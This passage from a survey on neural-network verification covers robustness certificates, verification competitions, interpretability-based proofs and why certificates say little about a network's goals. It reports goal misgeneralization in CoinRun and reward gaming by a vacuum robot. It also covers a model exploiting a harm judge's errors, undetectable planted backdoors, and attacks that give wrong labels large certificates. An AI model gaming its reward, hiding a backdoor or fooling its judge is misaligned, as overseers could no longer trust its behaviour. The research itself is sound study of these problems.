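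They also proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved checking 3.7 million cases. The original system has a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range. Even within the range, the proof does not apply to the original system, because rounding can change an advisory.

### Closed-loop verification in 2026

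A separate yearly competition tests verifiers on closed-loop problems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). Most tools take a box of possible starting states and compute an enclosure of the controller's outputs. They then enclose all the states the physical system could reach before the next control step, and repeat. Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the errors accumulate.

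Together, the tools proved 14 of the benchmarks' 23 separate problems and found violations in seven. Five of the violations concern VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It must keep the aircraft more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. It does so when the aircraft starts with a slow descent, but not with a faster one. A violation does not mean the aircraft have collided, because they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally at that stage.

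Two problems are still open. In one, a spacecraft must dock without exceeding a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. This problem has only four state variables, but the curved shape of the speed limit makes it hard to verify. In the other, a controller must balance a pole on a cart. The tool CORA proved this only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds.

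The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The largest proof covers a drone with 12 state variables over five seconds. CORA finished it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach (an extension of α,β-CROWN) took almost an hour, and JuliaReach could not prove it. As with image classifiers, training makes a large difference. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to be robust.

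How a system is modeled can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and the same controller fails under that assumption. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems.

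### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A database network that estimates how many records match a query should have this property, because a broader query cannot match fewer records. The small network from the first section,

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

is monotone in x1, because raising x1 raises both sums. It is not monotone in x2. At x1 = 0 the output is the absolute value of x2, so it falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0.

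Monotonicity compares a network's outputs for two unknown inputs, whereas local robustness involves only one. A verifier can handle this by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. If one input is fixed, its output is a known number and a single copy is enough.

Such properties used to be awkward to state in the competition's file format. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe several networks, or several runs of the same network, in one specification. The extended track already includes 50 monotonicity problems for the ACAS Xu networks.

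### Global robustness

Global robustness also compares two runs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for one output of a network f. For all inputs x and x′ in a given region,

if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Neither input is fixed in advance, so a proof covers pictures or sensor readings that nobody has collected yet.

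A classifier that uses more than one label cannot give every pair of nearby inputs the same label, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. Researchers therefore take into account the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives its top label. An earlier definition required every input near a confidently classified one to get the same label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, require agreement only if the network is confident about both inputs. With a 90% threshold, suppose a wristband classifies one movement as walking with 95% confidence and a nearly identical one as running with 60%. This violates the earlier definition but not theirs. Their definition suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person.

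Bounding the two runs separately gives a loose bound on their difference. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the small network's output ranges from 0 to 2, so separate bounds allow a difference of 2, however close the inputs are. Following the difference itself through the layers gives a much tighter bound. With ε = 0.1, the two runs differ by at most 0.2 in each of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

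Athavale and colleagues use this idea in a verifier called TwoSafe, which passes zonotopes for both runs and for their difference through the network together. The previous best method for confidence-based global robustness could handle 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe can verify networks with up to 561 inputs and either 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50 ReLUs. The test networks include one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors and one that classifies particles at CERN.

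Fukuda and colleagues add branch and bound. Their verifier, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between the two runs at a neuron, rather than on whether a single ReLU is active. On 817 problems, which included image classifiers, it solved more than methods that split individual ReLUs. It is incomplete, because fixing the sign of a difference does not determine whether either ReLU is active. Local verifiers can handle far larger networks.

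### Compact proofs of average accuracy

The methods described so far don't require understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether that understanding could shorten a proof. They verified a lower bound on accuracy averaged over all inputs, rather than a condition that every input must satisfy.

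Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks do this with an attention head that attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are at most 45, the 50 gets more than 99% of the attention. If the other three are all 49, it gets only about 53%.

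Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the model's true accuracy from its weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
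| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only simple inputs, those with at most three different numbers. The structure of the attention head guarantees that if the network is right on the relevant simple inputs, it is also right on mixtures of them. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, however long the input is.

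The sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the explanation. They find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which is faster but too pessimistic because the parts depend on some of the same numbers. Interval bounds are too pessimistic for the same reason. The averaging step partly reduces this pessimism by moving the average effect of one part into another before finding the worst cases.

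A shorter proof therefore gives a weaker guarantee, unless the explanation is very accurate. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks that matched the explanation more closely, when comparing proofs of the same type. But even the cubic bound of 95.31% allows errors on about 787,000 inputs.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. When the researchers replaced each weight matrix with its main pattern, the remaining parts were small and looked like noise. When the way these remainders combine is unknown, a proof has to allow for the worst case. For the attention scores, this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy bound useless. Such errors could build up further in networks with more layers.

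Later work applied the method to networks that learn modular addition and other group operations, which combine two elements into a third. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for a large share of its networks. Many of the others turned out not to work in the proposed way, so the proofs also tested the explanation. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. Since AI systems now write long formal proofs, this may become less of an obstacle than the accumulating errors.

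*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check explanations of individual circuits, the parts of a transformer that perform a particular task. A solver can prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a stated set, or return an input on which they differ. The paper does not aim to verify whole language models.

### Use in aviation certification

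Regulators must approve safety-critical aviation equipment before it flies, so companies that make it have a strong reason to want such proofs. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed three networks to VNN-COMP that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. They have 400 to 800 inputs, taken from sensor readings over time. The properties include robustness, monotonicity and limits on the estimate for certain readings. The company considers checking a trained network crucial for showing that it has no unintended functions, according to its account reproduced by Ladner and colleagues.

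In 2023, Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint study on using formal methods for learning assurance, the evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. The study does not set certification rules. Collins presents its networks as a realistic example for future avionics and does not claim that regulators have approved them on the basis of formal proofs. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, also from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, but it does not set a minimum level that every product must reach.

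Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could also help with certification. If the deployed system rounds its inputs to a grid, it behaves like a large lookup table, and engineers can check it by running the network on every grid point, whatever the network's size or design. This is practical for five inputs, but not for a camera image with thousands of pixels.

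## What a certificate leaves open, inside and outside its region

A certificate of local robustness guarantees that a network gives the same label throughout a small region. The label may still be wrong, and the network may do anything outside the region.

### A constant label can be wrong

A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every input and every radius. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for randomized smoothing, in which the base classifier returns one particular label 75% of the time, whatever the picture. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, that label would be right for one picture in ten.

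Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions that have certificates, but only because people have already labelled the test pictures. A network in use receives pictures without labels, so a certificate shows only that the network's prediction stays the same for nearby pictures. Cullen and colleagues point out that a picture an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.

### Changes that ought to change the label

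The usual specification assumes that no change within ε turns one object into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on MNIST. For each handwritten digit, a program searched the training set, allowing small rotations and shifts, for the most similar picture of a different digit. It then used that picture to alter the original by at most ε in ℓ∞ distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% of its pictures and the researcher for 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

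Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the program had altered at this radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the pictures altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The certificates were valid, and a network that recognised the new digits would have failed certification.

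A radius of 0.4 is large enough to redraw a digit. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an attacker can raise parts of the background to 0.4 and lower the original strokes to 0.6. The new grey strokes are almost as bright as the old ones, and a person may read a different digit. A network that treats everything below 0.5 as background ignores the new strokes, so it is robust but gives the wrong label when a person reads a different digit. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no network can classify two digits differently and be robust at both.

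A smaller radius avoids this problem but leaves out many harmless changes. Ideally, a distance measure would always place pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the pictures, because with that measure one could label any picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

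For photographs, the problem appears mainly at larger radii than verifiers usually handle. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures. They also cite a change of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a shower curtain. The radius commonly used for CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

The specification can also be too strict. If a sloppy 7 already looks like a 1, a network that switches its answer from 7 to 1 after a small change has not made an obvious mistake. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined 695 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for one MNIST network. In 48 cases, at least three of nine other classifiers agreed with the new label. Checking by hand, the researchers judged the new label reasonable in 79 cases, or 11%. For a CIFAR-10 network, the share was about 6%.

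### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered pictures so that they still look natural but receive a wrong label with a large certificate. Their Shadow Attack makes changes much larger than the certified radius, but keeps them smooth and limits shifts in colour, so they are hard to notice. An ordinary attack often stops just past the boundary between two labels, where any certificate would be small. The Shadow Attack continues until nearby pictures also get the wrong label. To attack randomized smoothing, it looks for a change that makes the base classifier mislabel hundreds of noisy copies at once.

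The table shows the average certified radius for unaltered and attacked pictures.

| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certificates than the unaltered pictures at every noise level. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, although the attack tried just ten of the 999 wrong labels.

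The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certificates are deterministic. At ε = 8/255, the larger networks correctly labelled and certified an average of 28.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They gave a certified wrong label to 32.7% of the attacked images.

These certificates are all correct. The altered picture lies outside the original's certified region, and its own neighbours share its label. But anyone who treats a large radius as a sign that a picture is genuine will be misled.

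Certificates can help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows there is no adversarial example within it and can start searching further out. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues used this approach to find minimal adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks did, with a median change more than 10% smaller. They therefore recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

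### Outside the certified region

Many everyday changes take a picture out of its certified region. Brightening every pixel value by 9/255 moves it outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along sharp edges by far more. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. A verifier may also certify a wrong label for an unfamiliar object. For example, a CIFAR-10 network given a picture of a piano has to choose one of its ten labels, none of which is right.

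The small network from the first section shows how little a certificate restricts behaviour elsewhere. Its label is A when y is below 2.5, and its certified region is the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. Add one more ReLU, multiplied by any number K:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + K·ReLU(x1 − 1).

Inside the square, x1 is at most 1, so the new term is zero and the output is exactly what it was before. Every certificate for the square therefore survives, as does any other property that someone has proved about the outputs there. Outside the square, the output can change without limit as K grows:

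| Input | Original output | K | New output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | any | 2 | stays A |
| (1.1, 0) | 2.2 | 10 | 3.2 | A becomes B |
| (1.1, 0) | 2.2 | 1,000 | 102.2 | A becomes B |
| (1.5, 0) | 3 | −10 | −2 | B becomes A |

The same construction works for a photograph. If cᵢ is the original value of input xᵢ, then ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ − ε) and ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ − ε) are both zero everywhere in the ball. At any point outside the ball, at least one of these ReLUs is positive. A CIFAR-10 picture needs 6,144 ReLUs. Adding a large multiple of their sum to one label's score makes the network choose that label almost everywhere outside the ball, without affecting the certificate.

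Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this structure, and tests on other inputs would probably reveal it. But the evidence about those inputs would then come from the tests rather than the certificate. A Lipschitz network cannot include a term with a very large K, because its design limits how fast the output can change anywhere, but it can still give wrong labels further away.

### How much of the input space a certificate covers

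All possible CIFAR-10 pictures, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, form a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A ball of radius 8/255 covers at most 16/255 of the range in each dimension, so its share of the cube's volume is at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴.

Certificates for all 10,000 test pictures would cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the cube.

These numbers make certificates look worse than they are. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) describe most of the cube as noise, with natural images forming a thin surface inside it. The network doesn't need to label noise correctly. The volume is also tiny mostly because the cube has so many dimensions. Even a box that covered 90% of the range in every dimension would fill only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the cube. The share of realistic inputs that fall in a certified region is a fairer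 measure.

Certificates for a test set cover almost no new pictures. To be covered, a new photograph would have to match a certified one to within eight steps out of 255 at all 3,072 values, so in practice it would have to be a near-copy. Proofs of global robustness cover pictures that nobody has collected, but only for much smaller networks.

A test set can still support an estimate. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that a network's expected certified accuracy is a lower limit on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within ε. The proof assumes that a change within ε never alters the true label. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99.9% confidence that the expected certified accuracy is at most 1.9 percentage points below the score measured on 10,000 test pictures. A measured score of 66.04%, which one of the CIFAR-10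 networks in the 2026 competition had, would therefore imply at least 64.1% on new pictures.

This holds only if the new pictures come from the same source as the test set and nobody used the test set to choose the training settings, which researchers often do. The score is also an average, so it doesn't identify the roughly one third of new pictures for which the network will give a wrong label or the verifier will fail to find a proof. Running the verifier on a new picture may show whether the network's label is stable, but not whether it is correct.

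### The case for certificates

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates despite these limits. A certificate rules out both known and future attacks that change the input by at most ε, so it ends the cycle of attack and defence for that one threat.

Mangal and colleagues describe a system that answers only when it can certify the input it receives. Suppose an attacker has changed a picture by at most ε. The original is then within ε of the picture the system received, so if the system certifies that picture at radius ε, the network gives both the same label. The attack hasn't changed the answer, though the answer may be wrong for both pictures. An attacker can still make the system less useful by causing it to refuse many inputs. The system also has to compute certificates very quickly, which is one reason they favour Lipschitz networks.

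They regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and cite evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate at inputs where they are robust. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can improve security, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. The two papers largely agree on what a certificate proves. Whether a certificate improves security in practice depends on whether real attackers stay within ε and on how people use the result.

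### Wider sets of permitted changes

Another response is to certify more kinds of change. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify, in general, when two pictures mean the same thing. A second network could judge their similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Particular kinds of change are easier to specify.

A rotation, for example, depends on a single number, the angle. A verifier could compute the range of each pixel's value over all permitted angles, but the box formed by those ranges would include a huge number of images that no rotation produces. Durand and colleagues instead bound each pixel's value with linear functions of the angle, which a verifier can use directly. Their method extends earlier work on rotations and similar two-dimensional changes to a camera moving in three dimensions. It is designed for mostly flat scenes, such as traffic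 signs and road markings.

They tested 100 pictures from each of several standard datasets. They certified 76% of MNIST pictures for sideways camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5° and none for turns of up to 10°. For CIFAR-10, they certified 7% at 5°. They certified no traffic sign pictures for any of the six kinds of camera movement, although some runs reached the time limit. They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, which had not been trained for robustness. They certified 16% of its test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. Both changes are small for an aircraft, but 10 centimetres is far larger than the hundredth of a millimetre in the competition's robot benchmark.

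*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses controllers that act on camera images in which several objects may each move or turn differently.

Randomized smoothing can cover larger changes, with its usual small chance of error. For changes in brightness, Li and colleagues add noise to the amount of brightening instead of to the pixels. This works because brightening a picture twice is the same as brightening it once by a larger amount. Two rotations are not exactly the same as one, because each rotation requires estimating values that fall between pixels, so the method instead adds noise to the pixels, samples many angles, and bounds how much the picture can change between the sampled angles. On ImageNet, it reached 30.4% certified accuracy for all rotations of up to 30° in either direction. *GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to defocus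 blur, zoom blur and pixelation, but its certified accuracy for these was lower than for simpler changes.

Fog and changes in lighting are much harder to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, therefore trained a generator on pairs of pictures, one of which is a changed version of the other. The generator g takes a picture x and a list of numbers z that controls the change. The permitted set is

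S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

An ε-ball again defines the perturbation set, but it limits the latent vector z instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter combined such sets with randomized smoothing to certify networks against image corruptions and changes in lighting.

A verifier can also analyse the generator and the classifier together. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) did this for slanted MNIST digits and for fog in CIFAR-10 pictures. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), some other work on verifying generative models assumed that the generator was piecewise linear, which rules out the most advanced generators.

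A certificate based on a generator covers only the images that the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter measure how closely their generators can reproduce real altered images, including ones that were not in the training data. A good score is evidence that the generator can produce changes like those in the data. But a generator trained on light fog may never produce thick fog, and the certificate would then not cover it.

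## Why a robustness certificate says nothing about a network's goals

Certifying a wider set of changes covers more inputs, but the certificate still shows only that the network's answer stays the same. It gives almost no information about what the network is trying to bring about. People also want to know this about powerful AI systems, because a capable system with the wrong aim could do more damage than one that merely makes mistakes.

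### What a goal could be

Researchers use the word "goal" for a network in two main ways. On the behavioural view, a network has a goal if assuming that goal predicts what the network brings about across many situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They compare two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. One is that the agent is heading for a particular square, and the other is that it picks each move by a simple rule based on the kind of square in front of it.

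In a test on scripted paths, one policy always went to the square where its target used to be, even after the target had moved. Its paths were millions of times as probable under the goal-directed explanation as under the alternative, so the method classed the policy as goal-directed, with the wrong goal. Another policy had memorised a single route and wandered at random elsewhere. The method gave it only a 7% chance of being goal-directed.

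On the other view, goals are inside the network. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes them as representations that steer behaviour towards actions likely to achieve the goal and away from those unlikely to. The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with bad internal goals could behave well for as long as that was useful to it.

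Some researchers doubt that today's language models have goals at all. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that they do not meet the core conditions for autonomous agency, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation for them is that they promote goals.

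In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for it. Even if a mouse does reach cheese, it might have wanted that piece, any cheese, or just food.

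If they are right, a question about a network's goal may have no single correct answer. There is still a fact about what the network will do in untested situations, and the argument about certificates depends only on that fact.

### The CoinRun agent

The best-known example of a trained network with the wrong aim comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A network controls the character by receiving a picture of the game and choosing a move. Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to collect more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

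The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned something else that earned just as much reward during training.

In a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels (*CoinRun*, 2023). A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

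The agent could have been aiming either to run right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Training had produced the aim of running right in the agent's moves and the aim of reaching the wall in the critic's estimates, but not the aim of getting the coin in either.

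The table shows which way an agent with each aim would go.

| Situation | Seeks the coin | Seeks the wall | Runs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | right | right | right |
| Training level with slight pixel noise | right | right | right |
| Coin behind the agent | left | right | right |
| At a passable end wall, coin behind the agent | left | stays | right |

Suppose that a verifier had certified the agent's move at every frame of its training levels, for changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. Moving the coin would change many values by far more than that, so every picture in every certified region shows the coin where it was in training. All three aims lead to the same moves on these pictures, so the certificates would be consistent with any of them.

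Certifying the network on frames with the coin in a new place wouldn't help much either. At a frame with the coin behind the agent, the certified move would be "right", which would reveal the wrong aim, but running the network once on that frame would reveal it too. The certificate adds only that slightly altered versions of the frame produce the same move.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent sought it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

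### Behaviour in one setting rarely settles the next

Better data would not always fix the kind of problem seen in CoinRun. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how to infer a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations. It shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite.

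An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, so knowing the goal would not be enough to predict them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is the best average outcome. It has correctly learned that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at one level.

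Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has learned, but they make opposite predictions for the new patients.

| What the AI believes | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

An observer who has watched the AI treat the original patients can't tell which model the AI has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule out one of the AI's choices in a new setting. Ruling out a choice is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old setting. This gives some hope for systems that people have observed in many settings, but a certified region is a tiny part of one setting.

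### Certificates for reward

Some certificates for reinforcement learning cover the total reward an agent collects as well as its individual moves, which sounds closer to a guarantee about goals. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing to certify both. An attacker can change what the agent observes at every step by up to ε in ℓ2 distance, but cannot change the actual state of the game.

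For a single move, the method averages the network's estimate of future reward over many noisy copies of the observation. Let q1 and q2 be the averages for the best move and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible estimate is 0 and the highest is 1. The move cannot change within a distance of

σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)).

With q1 = 0.8, q2 = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this radius is about 0.042. The formula has the same form as the one for image classifiers.

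One version of the method bounds the total reward by searching every sequence of moves an attacker could cause. If ε is below the radius at every step, no move changes, and in a game without randomness the reward stays the same. Otherwise, the search branches at each step where the move could change, follows every branch to the end, and takes the lowest total as the bound. The number of branches can grow quickly.

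A faster version adds noise to the observations throughout many whole games. For a game of H steps, the p-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of rewards from noisy games without an attack. The guarantee weakens in longer games because the attacker has more chances to interfere.

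Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a driving simulator. Agents for the road-crossing game Freeway were much easier to certify than agents for Pong, where the search gave useful bounds only against very small changes.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward for several measures of distance and gets tighter results. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend its method to people who care about bad outcomes more than the average does. They replace the average of the reward X with

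(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)], with β below zero.

A policy that earns 0 or 2 points with equal probability averages 1 point, but its value under this measure is 0.57 at β = −1. Training agents to avoid risk usually raised their certified bounds, particularly against large changes, until the agents became too cautious and the bounds fell again. The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation.

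In all this work, the designers choose both the reward function and the environment. On the CoinRun training levels, the agent that seeks the coin and the agent that runs right both earn 10 points. The attacker can blur the agent's view of the coin but can't move the coin, so a guaranteed minimum reward would be consistent with either goal.

A guarantee about the average score on levels with randomly placed coins would distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that doesn't. An agent that finds 59.13% of the coins averages 5.9 points, so a certified average of 9 would rule it out. But someone would first have to think of moving the coin, and an ordinary test on the same levels would then expose the problem too.

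Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose reward, unlike CoinRun's, is wrong. The robot is rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects, so it dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. A certificate could correctly guarantee a very high minimum amount of dirt collected by this robot.

### No formula for harm or deception

A proof that a system never does anything harmful or deceptive would not have to mention its goals, but it would need definitions of harm and deception. These are even harder to write than a definition of a cat in pixels, because neither property depends only on the network's output. For example, "The backup is complete" is honest if the system has made the backup, but a lie if it has deleted the files and has a record of doing so. No condition on the tokens alone can distinguish the two cases.

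DeepMind's researchers suggested learning such specifications from people's judgements. Suppose that a second network, the judge, estimates how harmful a reply is. Let h(x, y) be its score for the reply y to the prompt x. A verifier could then try to prove that

h(x, f(x)) < t for every prompt x in some set,

where t is the highest acceptable score. Even if a verifier could handle two large language models at once, this would show only that the judge never objects. The judge is a trained network with mistakes of its own. If it were wrong about only one reply in a million, it would still be wrong about roughly 10²²⁹ of the possible 50-token replies. A model trained to satisfy the judge may learn to produce exactly those.

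Proving the judge correct would require a definition of harm to compare it with, and the judge was supposed to make that definition unnecessary. People can test the judge on examples they have labelled themselves. That may be good evidence, but tests cover only the examples tried, and the proof about the first network cannot be more reliable than the judge it refers to.

### Robustness makes bad behaviour dependable too

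Swapping the names of two labels in any certified classifier leaves the margins between its scores unchanged, so every certificate remains valid at the same radius. But wherever the network used to choose one of those two labels, it now chooses the other. Swapping an agent's moves in the same way can turn any certified policy that steers away from an obstacle into one that steers towards it, with the same certificates.

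Certified accuracy would reveal the swap, but only on examples people have already labelled. Elsewhere, the certificates don't constrain the network's output at all, as the extra ReLU in the previous section showed.

Robustness makes an agent's behavior harder to disrupt, which is an advantage only if the behavior is good. After certification, an attacker would find it harder to stop the CoinRun agent from running past the coin.

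Tests cannot always reveal behaviour that a certificate doesn't cover. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs would detect.

### What certificates do rule out

A certificate does exclude some goals, those that would require a different action inside the certified region. Suppose an agent behaves normally unless one corner of the picture becomes slightly brighter. If that change is within ε, a sound verifier cannot certify the agent at that picture. A certificate there would therefore rule out this trigger without anyone having to guess where it was.

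A robustness certificate is useful against outsiders who want to take control of a system through tiny changes to its inputs. It is less useful against someone who builds a trigger into the system, because they can choose a larger change, such as a coloured sticker, a date or an unusual phrase. An agent that has learned the wrong goal can go wrong without any trigger. The CoinRun agent did so in ordinary images because the coin was in a different place than in training.

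### Specifying a catastrophe

Defenders of formal methods make a better argument, that nobody needs to know a system's goals if a proof shows it cannot cause a catastrophe. They are right. When Bak and Tran searched for collisions under the ACAS Xu networks, it didn't matter whether the networks had goals. A proof that no collision was possible would have been just as good for a network whose goal was to cause one. Christiano hoped for the same kind of guarantee about catastrophic actions.

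A family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI tries to extend this to much more general systems. Each proposal combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach and names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as its two most substantive critics on record. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) would include formal verification among several approaches, but thinks that many papers promise too much.

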